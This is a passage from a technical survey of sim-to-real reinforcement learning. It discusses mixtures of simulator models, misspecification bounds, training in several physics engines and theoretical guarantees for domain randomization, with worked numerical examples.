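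Mixing can still reduce the worst case over several states. Suppose half of the track is smooth and half is rough, and each of two simulators is right about only one half:

| Model | Error on the smooth half | Error on the rough half | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth-track simulator | 0 | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| Rough-track simulator | 2 cm | 0 | 2 cm |
| Equal mixture | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| State-dependent mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

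In their theorem on several physics engines, Lei and colleagues assume that some fixed mixture has a smaller worst-case Wasserstein distance than any single engine. For a nearly deterministic robot, this assumption holds only if the engines make their largest errors in different states.

Averaging the predicted next states instead of their probabilities gives the right answer for the block, because half of 1 cm plus half of 3 cm is 2 cm. *The Rationale for Second Level Adaptation* (Narendra, Wang and Chen, 2015) uses this for linear systems with unknown parameters. For $m$ unknown parameters within known limits, $m+1$ models are enough to enclose the real parameter values in their convex hull. In a linear system, the right weights then make the models' prediction errors cancel, as −1 cm and +1 cm do for the block, so the controller can find the weights by looking for the combination that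 cancels the errors.

Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025), in *Function Encoders*, also combine predictions. They train neural networks as basis functions and fit the weights to a small amount of data from the new system. On a simulated four-legged robot, they trained with limb lengths and motor strengths between 0.5 and 1 times the standard values. Their method predicted best when the new dynamics lay in the span of the training dynamics, but they had to create these new dynamics artificially by adding up the dynamics of different robots. When they made the robot 1.5 to 2 times the standard size, they classed its dynamics as outside the span, and other methods predicted almost as well as theirs.

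### One draw per episode or one per step

"A mixture of two models" can mean that one model is drawn at random at the start of the episode and used throughout, or that a model is drawn again at every step. For example, suppose one coin has heads on both sides, another has tails on both sides, and each is drawn with probability 1/2. If a coin is drawn once, ten flips are all heads or all tails. If a coin is drawn before every flip, the result is the same as ten flips of a fair coin. Any single flip has a 1/2 chance of heads in both cases, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1/2 with a single draw and 1/1024 with repeated draws.

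The best policy also depends on how often a coin is drawn. Suppose an agent guesses each of ten flips, earns 1 for every correct guess and sees its reward. If the coin is drawn once per episode, an agent with memory can identify it after the first guess and average 9.5 correct guesses, while an agent without memory can average only 5. If a coin is drawn at every step, memory doesn't help and every policy averages 5.

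A per-step mixture is an ordinary MDP, because the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The state-dependent mixture of Modi and colleagues is of this kind, as are the mixtures in Ayoub and colleagues' span and Lei and colleagues' theorem. Ayoub and colleagues describe each base model as a hidden "mode" from which the next transition may come. *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (2021) draws altered dynamics at every step during training.

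*RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) and *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) both assume that one model is drawn per episode, as does the latent MDP that Chen and colleagues use to describe training. Chen and colleagues' real system, however, is a single fixed member of the set. *RL for Latent MDPs* notes that with $M$ models, the best policy without memory earns at least $1/M$ of what the best policy with memory earns. The coin example comes close to this limit, with 5 against 9.5. However, the best policy with memory can be very hard to compute. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites a proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

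*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) considers only policies without memory and maximises their average return over the models. Even with this restriction, the usual way of computing a policy fails, because a state has a different value in each model and the agent doesn't know which model it is in.

Confusing the two kinds of draw can lead to the wrong policy even if the base models and weights are right. In the spring task, suppose firm shoves never jam the block in one simulator and always jam it in another. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, their per-step mixture exactly matches the real system, where each firm shove has a 1 percent chance of jamming the block. If the engineer instead uses these weights to draw one simulator per episode, always shoving firmly returns about 99 on average over 100 steps, so training selects it over the gentle shove,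 which returns 95. On the real system, always shoving firmly returns about 63.

Lei and colleagues' theorem concerns a mixture of models at each step, but they train on separate engines in parallel, so each training episode uses only one engine.

### Missing mechanisms, delays and drift

If an outcome is impossible in every base model, it is impossible in every combination of them. Suppose no simulator in the base includes the 1 percent chance of a jam. Every combination then assigns probability 0 to a jam, even with negative weights, so $\theta$ is at least 0.02.

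Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*, using a small remote-controlled car that parks by drifting. Their simulator ignored tyre forces, so fitting its parameters to real data could not make the simulated tyres slip. They got much better predictions by training neural networks that start close to the simulator and can depart from it as data come in.

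The same researchers tested a similar method in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025). For four systems, they treated a detailed simulator as reality and a simpler one as the offline model. The networks started from the simple simulator with randomly varied parameters, plus a general correction term for what it left out. On gene expression in single cells, a greenhouse and a race car, the networks did just as well without the correction term. On a pendulum whose simple simulator had no friction or air resistance, they did worse without it. Dropping the term had also hurt on the race car in the 2024 paper, so the evidence for that system is mixed. The three successes are weak evidence that varied parameters cover reality, because the networks could depart from the simulator even without the correction term.

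The assumption can also fail for rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for three goals and then gave the robot a fourth. The policy adapted to a poor local optimum, which they attribute to misleading knowledge from training. If each reward function gives reward only for reaching its own goal, no combination of the three gives reward for reaching the fourth.

An actuator delay causes a different problem because it makes the next state depend on earlier commands. If the finger carries out each command one step late, the block stays in place when "wait" follows "wait" but moves when "wait" follows "push". A transition function that takes only the position and the current command can't describe this. Rothfuss and colleagues' car had a delay of about 80 milliseconds, or 2.4 steps at 30 commands a second. They solved the problem by adding the last three commands to the state, which grew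 from 6 to 12 numbers.

Enlarging the state is not enough if every base model responds immediately. When "push" is followed by "wait", the real block moves during the wait, but in every base model it stays still, so no combination of them is right. Some base models need delays, and Hu and colleagues list control delay among the parameters that can vary between simulators. Even then, a delay of 2.4 steps is not a random choice between two steps and three, just as 2 cm is not a mixture of 1 cm and 3 cm.

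If the real system changes over time, for example because its battery runs down, none of the four versions holds in general. Including the battery's voltage in the state can restore the state-dependent mixture if the robot can measure it. Otherwise the weights must change over time. Narendra and colleagues show this for a linear system whose parameters drift inside the convex hull. The method in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) updates the weights on learned basis functions at every control step, and it adapted faster than a standard meta-learning method on a real wheeled robot. The robot drove at moderate speeds, where terrain differences matter less. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a system that switches to whichever fixed model currently predicts best, then to an adjustable model once it predicts better than the fixed ones.

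### When the assumption is reasonable

The assumption is most convincing for random events over short time steps. Ayoub and colleagues give the example of queues with unknown arrival rates. Suppose one model averages one arrival per minute, another averages three, and the real queue averages two. Over one second, the chance of no arrival is 0.9835 in the first model and 0.9512 in the second. Their average, 0.9674, is almost exactly the real value, 0.9672. Over a minute, the average is 0.21 and the real value is 0.14. Mixing works for short steps because the arrival rate changes how often an event happens. It fails for friction, however short the step, because friction changes how far the block moves.

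Modi and colleagues argue for state-dependent weights because each model may be accurate in a different region. They cite 2002 experiments by Doya and colleagues in which models trained together specialised this way. Chen and colleagues defend the membership assumption by pointing out that engineers usually calibrate a simulator before they randomise it, so that the range of simulators covers the real system. Treven and colleagues reply that the assumption fails in many problems, including their own. Calibration makes coverage more likely when the error is a wrong parameter value, but it can't add a mechanism the simulator lacks.

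Zhang and colleagues consider their assumption too strict, because meta-learning works in many applications that violate it. A good policy is therefore still possible when the real system lies outside the convex hull of the known models, just as it is when the model gap is large.

The assumption can also be true and still be of little use. Modi and colleagues describe a branching maze with $2^H$ end points and two base models that agree on every movement. Every end point gives a reward of 1 in one model, and none does in the other. In the real maze exactly one end point gives the reward, so the maze is a state-dependent mixture with only two regions, the rewarded end point and everything else. But an agent that doesn't know the regions may have to try nearly all the end points to find the reward, which for $H=20$ means about a million.

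Modi and colleagues' main algorithm avoids this search because the engineer supplies the feature map. The engineer also has to supply $\theta$. Recordings alone cannot determine $\theta$, because its largest term may come from a state that does not appear in them.

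## What adding models to the base gains and costs

If no combination of the base models fits the real system well, an engineer can add more models. As long as the feature map stays the same, this can't worsen the best fit or raise $\theta$. Any weights for the old base also work for the new one, with zero on each added model, so the minimum that defines $\theta$ is taken over a larger set.

### How far the error can fall

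Suppose the real push moves the block 2 cm on average, and the engineer keeps adding simulators with push distances closer to 2 cm. The table gives L1 errors, first without noise and then with 1 cm of Gaussian noise in every push.

| Push distances in the base (cm) | $\theta$ without noise | Nearest single simulator, with noise | $\theta$ with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
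| 1, 1.5, 1.75, 2.25, 2.5, 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

With noise, $\theta$ approaches zero as the simulators approach the real track, and it falls faster than the error of the nearest single simulator. This is because an equal mixture of a push that is too short and one that is too long gets the average movement right and makes the spread only slightly too wide. Without noise, $\theta$ stays at 2 until the base contains a simulator with exactly the right push distance, because the L1 distance between two deterministic outcomes is 2 however slightly they differ.

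In general, $\theta$ approaches zero only if combinations of the base models come arbitrarily close to the real system, in the distance that defines $\theta$. Otherwise, adding models cannot bring $\theta$ below some positive value. For example, if the base omits the 1 percent chance of a jam, $\theta$ stays at or above 0.02 no matter how many push distances the engineer adds.

Real simulators have such floors too. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) fitted the contact parameters of three popular simulators to recordings of a cube tossed onto a table. The simulators reproduced impacts without a bounce surprisingly well, but generally not elastic ones. Domain randomization over the same parameters would probably not have helped, since it draws from the same family of models. According to *Physical AI*, randomizing over a narrow range of parameters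 can miss the real conditions and randomizing over a very broad one wastes the policy's capacity, but neither covers contact effects that the simulator doesn't model. *IDEA* suggests that this limit may explain how randomized policies performed on its real robots.

### Finding the weights on the real system

A low $\theta$ only means that good weights exist. The algorithm of Modi and colleagues searches for them by running policies on the real system. It takes the base models, the feature map and $\theta$ as given, and assumes that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. The accuracy the engineer wants is $\varepsilon$, which from here on no longer stands for the L1 error. The algorithm starts with every possible set of weights and repeats four steps:

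1. Among the weights still in play, find those whose combined model has the highest achievable return. This is the *optimistic model*. Compute its best policy.
2. Run that policy on the real system and average the returns.
3. If the real return falls short of the predicted one by no more than $\tfrac34\varepsilon+(3\sqrt{dK}+1)H\theta$, stop and keep the policy.
4. Otherwise, collect more real episodes with the same policy, discard all weights that predict them badly, and go back to the first step.

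The fourth step does not compare whole distributions of next states, which would need far too much data when there are many states. It compares one number. Let $V_{h+1}$ be the value function of the optimistic model from step $h+1$ onwards. With a single set of weights for all states ($d=1$), the algorithm computes from $n$ real episodes

$$y=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(r_h^{i}+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^{i})\big),\qquad z_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{M_k}\big[r+V_{h+1}(s')\mid s_h^{i},a_h^{i}\big]$$

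Here $y$ comes from the rewards and next states that actually occurred, and $z_k$ from what base model $M_k$ predicts for the same states and actions. The algorithm keeps the weights $w$ only if

$$\Big|\,y-\sum_k w_kz_k\Big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{12\sqrt{K}}+H\theta$$

The spring task is a small example, with all rewards divided by 100. The real system is a 0.99 to 0.01 mixture of a simulator in which firm shoves never jam the block and one in which they always do, so $\theta=0$. The optimistic model puts all the weight on the first simulator. Its best policy is to shove firmly at every step, with a predicted return of 1. The real return is about 0.63, so the algorithm continues. The jams in the new episodes rule out every mixture in which the chance of a jam is far from 1 percent. In all the remaining mixtures, the best policy is to shove gently until near the end of the episode. Its predicted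 return of about 0.95 matches the real return, so the algorithm stops without needing to find the exact chance of a jam.

Optimism makes the stopping rule safe. When $\theta=0$, the elimination step keeps the true weights with high probability, so the highest predicted return is at least as high as the best real return. A policy that achieves this predicted return must then be close to the best.

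If the policy falls short, the shortfall equals the sum of the optimistic model's one-step errors along the real episodes, measured with that model's own value function. The elimination step tests this sum, so it removes the optimistic model along with a large share of the remaining weights. Modi and colleagues prove that each round cuts the volume of an ellipsoid around these weights to at most 60 percent of its previous value, which limits the number of rounds to roughly $dK$ times a logarithm.

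### The guarantee and its growth with K

The theorem states that, with high probability, the algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{d^3K^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

real episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and returns a policy with a transfer loss of at most

$$\varepsilon+\big(3\sqrt{dK}+2\big)H\theta$$

Neither formula includes the number of states or actions, which is the main reason to assume a combination of known models.

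More real data can reduce $\varepsilon$, but not the second term. An engineer who knew the best weights and trained in that combined model would still risk a loss of $2H\theta$. The other part, $3\sqrt{dK}\,H\theta$, arises because the algorithm has to find the weights. When $\theta$ is above zero, even the best weights can fail to match the data by up to $H\theta$, so the elimination test has to tolerate that much error. Because there are $dK$ weights, the algorithm can cut the ellipsoid reliably only if the shortfall is at least $3\sqrt{dK}$ times this tolerance, so it has to accept any smaller shortfall.

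Take $d=1$, $H=50$ and $\theta=0.001$. With four base models, the misspecification loss can be as high as

$$(3\sqrt4+2)\times50\times0.001=0.4$$

on a scale where no policy can earn more than 1. With sixteen models and the same $\theta$, it is 0.7. The larger base gives the better guarantee only if the twelve extra models bring $\theta$ below 4/7 of its old value, or about 0.00057. With 36 models and an unchanged $\theta$, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. If the base omits the 1 percent jam, $H\theta$ is already at least 1 and the guarantee is empty for a base of any size.

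The engineer also has to know that $\theta$ has fallen. The algorithm uses $\theta$ in both of its tests and may discard the best weights if the supplied value is too low. An engineer who adds twelve simulators but cannot show that they improve the fit has to keep the old $\theta$, so the guarantee gets worse even if the fit has improved.

How quickly $\theta$ falls depends on what the new models vary. As an illustration, suppose the base models form a grid over $p$ physical parameters, such as friction and mass, and $\theta$ is proportional to the spacing of the grid. Then $\theta$ shrinks like $K^{-1/p}$, and the main part of the misspecification loss changes like

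$$\sqrt{K}\times K^{-1/p}=K^{\frac12-\frac1p}$$

This falls only if $p$ is below 2. With noisy dynamics, $\theta$ can shrink with the square of the spacing, as it roughly does in the last column of the block table, and then the loss falls for $p$ below 4. For each halving of the grid spacing, leaving out logarithms and the smaller term $2H\theta$:

| Parameters $p$ | Models | Real episodes | Loss if $\theta$ halves | Loss if $\theta$ falls to a quarter |
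|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×0.71 | ×0.35 |
| 2 | ×4 | ×16 | ×1 | ×0.5 |
| 3 | ×8 | ×64 | ×1.41 | ×0.71 |
| 4 | ×16 | ×256 | ×2 | ×1 |

All of this concerns an upper bound, which may be very loose. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem's constants give about 1.2 trillion real episodes for four models and 26 trillion for sixteen, so nobody should read the bound as a forecast. Modi and colleagues also know of no computationally efficient way to find the optimistic model, even when the number of states is finite.

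The square root may reflect a real limit rather than the method of proof. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) considers one-step decisions in which the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, up to a small error. In the worst case, every algorithm loses at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ times that error per decision. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves a lower bound with the same factor for tasks with many steps. But in both results $d$ counts features and the learner has no base models, so they don't show how the loss must grow with $K$.

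### Cheaper ways to use a large base

The engineer can avoid the factor $\sqrt K$ by giving up mixtures and instead training one policy on each base model, running all the policies on the real system and keeping the best. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that any class of models can be converted into a class of policies of the same size by taking the best policy for each model. The thesis then looks for guarantees that assume nothing about the real system, partly because even mild misspecification can sometimes make the usual guarantees fail.

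For returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 4,100 real episodes are enough to choose among four policies to within 0.1, with a 5 percent chance of failure. Choosing among sixteen takes about 21,000. The transfer loss is then at most $0.1+2H\theta_1$, where $\theta_1$ is the error of the nearest single base model. Adding models cannot increase $\theta_1$, but $\theta_1$ may be much larger than $\theta$, the error of the best mixture. With four models, the guarantee for mixtures has the smaller misspecification term only if $\theta$ is less than a quarter of $\theta_1$. With sixteen, $\theta$ must be less than a seventh of $\theta_1$.

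If one of the base models is exactly right, the cost of a large base can be smaller still. Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that controls a system continuously, without resets, and has $m$ candidate models. The agent keeps a running total of each model's one-step prediction errors. At intervals it picks a model at random, favouring those with small totals, and follows that model's policy with some added noise so that it keeps learning. Over $N$ steps, its total loss compared with the policy for the true model is on the order of

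$$\frac{d_u(\ln N+\ln m)}{\Delta}$$

where $d_u$ is the number of control inputs and $\Delta$ measures how different the models are from each other. Going from four models to sixteen only doubles $\ln m$. The difference from $K^2$ is not surprising, since picking one model from a list requires much less information than estimating a weight for each.

A finer grid has a drawback here too, because neighbouring models become harder to tell apart and $\Delta$ shrinks. Muehlebach and colleagues can relax the assumption that one model is right, but only if a single candidate is closest to the real system everywhere. On the half-smooth, half-rough track, neither simulator meets that condition.

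### Choosing the regions

On that track, letting the weights differ between the halves reduces $\theta$ to zero without any new models. But it raises $d$ from 1 to 2, which multiplies the theorem's number of real episodes by eight, and it works only if the engineer knows where the smooth half ends. Modi and colleagues therefore ask whether an algorithm could instead choose the feature map from a list of $N$ candidates. They prove two negative results.

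The first uses the branching maze with a single rewarded end point among $2^H$. Each candidate map gives a different end point its own region, so $N=2^H$, and the number of episodes must grow almost in proportion to $N$.

The second result shows that this problem can remain even when the maps are ordered from coarse to fine, with each one splitting up the regions of the one before. Two maps are enough to produce it. The coarse map treats the whole maze as one region, and the fine map gives every end point its own. In one version of the maze, each end point gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, so the coarse map is right and an efficient algorithm should stop early. In the other version, a single end point has a slightly higher probability, $1/2+2\varepsilon$, and only the fine map can represent it. Telling the two versions apart takes on the order of $2^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or about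 100 million for $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The problem disappears if the algorithm is given the best return possible on the real system, though an engineer rarely knows that figure. The algorithm can then start with a coarse map, test the resulting policy, and move to a finer map, with up to twice as many regions, whenever the return is too low. Overall, this does nearly as well as using the right map from the start.

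### Training in several physics engines

The most direct way to add a different kind of model is to use another physics engine, since engines differ in how they calculate contact and not only in their parameter values. Lei and colleagues did this for their humanoid robot in *PolySim*. Their theorem states that a mixture $Q=\sum_i w_iP_i$ of the engines' transition functions has a smaller gap than any single engine, or at most an equal one:

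$$G(Q)\le\min_i G(P_i),\qquad G(P)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|J_P(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

The proof starts from the Wasserstein bound on the performance gap and requires more assumptions than the theorem's wording suggests. Besides assuming that some mixture is strictly closer to reality than any single engine, the proof requires $Q$ to be the closest mixture. The bound must also be tight for the best single engine, meaning that some policy in the class $\Pi$ has a performance gap almost as large as the bound allows. Otherwise, the mixture has a smaller upper bound but not necessarily a smaller gap.

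The claim can fail on the half-smooth track. The equal mixture has a smaller worst-case error than either simulator, but if $\Pi$ contains only policies that stay on the smooth half, the smooth-track simulator predicts their returns perfectly and the mixture generally doesn't. The mixture's error also depends on its weights. If the engineer adds a third simulator that is 10 cm off everywhere and trains equally in all three, the mixture's worst-case error rises from 1 cm to 4 cm. The best weighting would give the new simulator zero weight, so adding it doesn't change the lowest achievable error, but parallel training doesn't find that weighting.

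Lei and colleagues trained policies to imitate 14 recorded motions in three engines, IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, and tested them in a fourth, MuJoCo. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body ever exceeded 0.5 m. Policies trained only in IsaacGym succeeded in 50.0 percent of attempts, compared with 12.1 percent for Genesis and 3.6 percent for IsaacSim. Policies trained in all three succeeded in 56.4 percent.

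The paper's abstract reports a gain of 52.8 percentage points over the worst engine. The 6.4-point gain over the best engine, IsaacGym, is more relevant to whether a larger base helps. All the success rates are consistent with 140 attempts per test, probably ten for each motion. If so, the gain over IsaacGym is nine more successful attempts.

These results also confuse the number of engines with the choice of engines. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together reached only 10.0 percent in MuJoCo, slightly less than Genesis alone, so much of the 56.4 percent may come from including IsaacGym. Pairs did better when the unseen engine was not MuJoCo:

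| Unseen test engine | Training pair | Success with each alone (%) | Success with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | IsaacSim, Genesis | 3.6, 12.1 | 10.0 |
| IsaacGym | IsaacSim, Genesis | 14.3, 4.3 | 40.0 |
| IsaacSim | IsaacGym, Genesis | 32.1, 72.1 | 82.9 |

The gains in the last two rows are good evidence that training in a second engine can help, at least for transfer to another simulator. Adding an engine can also lower success somewhat in the engines already used for training. When Genesis was added to IsaacSim and IsaacGym, success in IsaacGym fell from 100 to 92.9 percent.

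Another test compared adding engines with ordinary parameter randomization, but on only one motion. In MuJoCo, policies trained with randomized parameters in IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, as did a policy trained in both engines without randomization. A policy trained in all three engines succeeded in 100 percent of attempts.

The engines have to run at the same time. Training in one engine after another produced gains of less than 5 points in two unseen engines and losses in the other two, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the policy forgetting earlier engines. One round of parallel training in all three engines takes 5.0 seconds, which is only slightly longer than the slowest engine takes alone but more than twice the 2.1 seconds IsaacGym takes alone.

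Lei and colleagues also used a real Unitree G1 humanoid to test policies trained in several engines with randomized parameters. They report that every deployment succeeded, but they give no success rates and don't compare these policies with one trained in a single engine. Their measurements therefore show a benefit from extra engines only for transfer between simulators.

Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test against reality in *PaletteSim*. They trained a neural network to imitate four engines: MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. Two extra input numbers set the style of contact. Each engine has its own quarter of the plane of possible values, and points between the quarters give intermediate contact behaviour. Unlike a probability mixture of two engines, a point halfway between them can give a single intermediate bounce. In one box toss, the best landing prediction from any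 of the original engines, across all the masses tested, was off by 7.0 mm. The network, with fitted inputs, was off by 0.10 mm.

One toss with fitted inputs is weak evidence, so Son and colleagues also measured errors on data they had not used for fitting: 85 other box tosses and, for a walking G1, the half second after each fitted clip. A network trained on all four engines but set to the best single style had lower errors than one trained only on MuJoCo. Fitting the style freely lowered the errors by a further 20.4 percent for walking and 8.1 percent for the box. Because the study compares only one engine with four, we can't tell from it at what point adding another engine stops helping.

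In their final test, Son and colleagues trained one walking policy in the network, with a random contact style in each episode, and another in MJWarp, a fast version of MuJoCo. When both policies received the same commands on a real G1, the first policy's average position error was 25.9 percent lower. The two simulators differ in more than the number of engines, so the extra engines may account for only part of the improvement. No style setting lets the network reproduce effects that all four engines leave out. Son and colleagues list deforming bodies and slack in the motors' gears as examples.

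## What theory guarantees for meta-learning across simulators

Training on many simulators can prepare an agent for the real system in two ways. A policy with memory can learn to recognise which simulator it is in from what happens during an episode, and then needs no training on the real system. Alternatively, the simulators can supply only a good starting policy, which a learning algorithm keeps adjusting with real data. Researchers have proved guarantees for both approaches, under quite different assumptions about the real system.

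### Recognising the simulator during an episode

Chen and colleagues analyse domain randomization with $M$ simulators that share their states, actions and rewards but differ in their transitions. Training is then a latent MDP in which the program draws each simulator with probability $1/M$. Chen and colleagues take for granted that training finds the policy with the highest average return,

$$\pi_{\text{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}J_m(\pi),$$

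where $J_m$ is the return in simulator $m$ and $\pi$ ranges over all policies with memory. The engineer then runs $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ on the real system as it is. The theorems bound its transfer loss there.

In the earlier example with a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, an agent with memory makes only half a wrong guess per episode on average, however long the episode is.

Memory helps less if the coins are hard to tell apart. Suppose one lands heads with probability $1/2+x$ and the other with probability $1/2-x$. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/x^2$ flips, and until then acting on a wrong belief about the coin loses $2x$ per flip, so the total loss is on the order of $1/x$. If an episode of $H$ flips is too short to tell them apart, the loss is at most $2xH$. The loss is largest when $x$ is around $1/\sqrt H$, where these two limits meet, and it is then on the order of $\sqrt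 H$.

Chen and colleagues prove similar growth rates for much more general tasks. They assume that the real system is one of the $M$ simulators, and that in every simulator some policy can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average. For the easier case, they also assume that the simulators are *separated*: for any two of them, there is at least one state and action where their next-state distributions differ by at least $\delta$ in L1 distance. The transfer loss is then at most on the order of

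$$\frac{DM^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The horizon appears only inside logarithms. Fickinger and colleagues later improved the growth with $H$ from $\log^3H$ to $\log H$ by choosing the constants in the proof more carefully.

Without separation, the bound is on the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}.$$

This still grows more slowly than $H$, so the loss per step goes to zero in long episodes. No policy can improve much on this dependence on $H$. For any policy with memory, Chen and colleagues construct a set of simulators, one of which is the real environment, where the loss is at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$. This result requires at least 100 simulators and an episode of at least $DM$ steps. The policy must find one slightly better action among $M$ candidates, much as in the example of the nearly fair coins.

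The upper bound may greatly overstate how fast the loss grows with $M$ and $D$. With ten simulators, $D=10$ and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound exceeds $H$, the largest possible loss, for episodes shorter than about 1.7 million steps. At 30 commands a second, that is more than 15 hours. So the theorem explains why randomization with memory can work, but an engineer can't use it to predict the loss on a particular robot.

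### Mistakes the agent can't undo

The requirement that $D$ be finite rules out both running examples. The finger only pushes to the right, so no policy can bring the block back from 12 cm to 6 cm, and a jammed block stays jammed. Chen and colleagues argue that the requirement suits many robot tasks, since an arm can move from any position to any other in roughly constant time. It suits a walking robot only if the robot can get up after a fall.

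If $D$ is infinite, the loss can be of order $H$ even though the real system is in the set. In Chen and colleagues' counterexample, the agent starts by choosing one of $M$ actions. Each leads to a different part of the environment, which the agent can never leave, and in simulator $m$ only action $m$ leads to reward. The agent can't tell the simulators apart until it has chosen, and it can't then change its choice, so memory doesn't help. With ten simulators, any choice is wrong in nine of them and loses nearly all the reward there.

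### Why a good average implies a small loss

The proof avoids having to describe $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, which could behave in complicated ways. It constructs a simpler policy $\hat\pi$ whose transfer loss would be at most $C$ whichever simulator were the real system. Let $L_m(\pi)$ be the loss of $\pi$ in simulator $m$. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average return, it also has the lowest average loss:

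$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}L_m(\pi_{\text{DR}})\le\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}L_m(\hat\pi)\le C$$

The losses are nonnegative and sum to at most $MC$, so each is at most $MC$. This includes the transfer loss, because the real system is one of the simulators. The factor $M$ allows for the case where $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has zero loss in every simulator except the one that matches the real system.

For separated simulators, $\hat\pi$ runs a series of tests:

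1. It picks two of the remaining simulators and finds the state and action where they differ most.
2. It travels to that state. Since it doesn't yet know which simulator it is in, it tries the fastest route for each of the $M$ simulators in turn, for $2D$ steps each. One of these routes is right and succeeds at least half the time, so the state takes at most about $4MD$ steps to reach on average.
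3. It tries the action there and records the next state. It repeats this on the order of $1/\delta^4$ times, up to logarithms, and discards the simulator that makes the recorded outcomes less likely.
4. After $M-1$ such comparisons, one simulator is left, and $\hat\pi$ follows the best policy for it until the end.

Each step of testing loses at most one unit of reward, so $C$ is on the order of $DM^2/\delta^4$, and the factor $M$ from the averaging argument turns $M^2$ into $M^3$. Chen and colleagues say that the powers of $M$ and $\delta$ may not be the best possible.

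Without separation, some simulators may be too similar to tell apart, so $\hat\pi$ follows the best policy for whichever remaining simulator has the highest achievable reward per step, rather than trying to identify the real one. It discards that simulator only when the simulator's prediction errors are larger than chance would explain. Until then, $\hat\pi$ earns about as much as the simulator predicts, which is at least as much as the best policy could earn on the real system. The loss of this $\hat\pi$ is on the order of $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, again before multiplying by $M$.

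The same inequality applies when training stops at a policy whose average return is $\eta$ below the best. The loss on the real system can then be as high as $M(C+\eta)$. With ten simulators, a shortfall of 1 percent on average could be a shortfall of 10 percent in the one that matches the real system. This is a practical concern because the best policy for a latent MDP is hard to compute.

### A real system outside the set

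Chen and colleagues prove nothing for a real system that isn't one of the simulators, but the simulation lemma fills part of the gap. Suppose the nearest simulator differs from the real system by at most $\varepsilon$ in L1 distance at every state and action. The averaging argument covers the loss in that simulator, and applying the lemma twice, once to $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ and once to the best real policy, gives

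$$L(\pi_{\text{DR}})\le MC+\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the extra term is about 5 when $H=100$ and about 500 when $H=1{,}000$. Recognising the simulator helps most in long episodes, but a small error in every simulator can also do the most damage there. To keep the extra term below $\sqrt H$, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink like $H^{-3/2}$.

When the error is large, the guarantee disappears. For example, suppose the simulators are noiseless and have push distances of 1 cm and 3 cm, while the real push distance is 2 cm. After the first real push, the policy has a history that no simulator can produce. Such histories contribute nothing to the average return in training, so a policy can be optimal on average and still do anything from then on. A neural network will probably treat a 2 cm push as something between the two it was trained on, and may well do fine, but the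 theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Infinitely many simulators

In practice, engineers usually draw physical parameters from continuous ranges. The set of simulators is then infinite, and the factor $M$ is useless. Chen and colleagues replace it with the reciprocal of a probability. Let $\nu$ be the distribution over simulators, and let $p_\epsilon$ be the probability that a draw from it lands within distance $\epsilon$ of the real system. The transfer loss is then at most on the order of

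$$\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\mathcal N)}}{p_\epsilon}+L_\nu\,\epsilon$$

Here $d_e$ and $\mathcal N$ measure how varied the set is, and $L_\nu$ limits how quickly the trained policy's return changes between simulators near the real one.

The probability $p_\epsilon$ can be tiny. Suppose the engineer randomizes five parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a simulator counts as close if every parameter is within 0.05 of its real value. Each parameter then has a 10 percent chance of being close, so $p_\epsilon=0.1^5$ and the first term is multiplied by 100,000. Since that term grows like $\sqrt H$, keeping the same loss per step would take an episode $10^{10}$ times as long. A tolerance of 0.1 cuts the factor to 3,125 but doubles $L_\nu\epsilon$. Halving every range through calibration gives the same factor without doubling $L_\nu\epsilon$, provided the real values stay inside the narrower ranges.

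The smoothness condition is also slightly too weak as Chen and colleagues state it, because it covers only the return of the trained policy. The best achievable return must also change smoothly near the real system. Otherwise, a large reward could be available in the real system but in no neighbouring simulator. Training would almost never draw the simulator that matches the real system, so the policy could ignore that reward with almost no loss in average return. If the best return changes at the same limited rate, the argument works with $2L_\nu\epsilon$ in place of $L_\nu\epsilon$.

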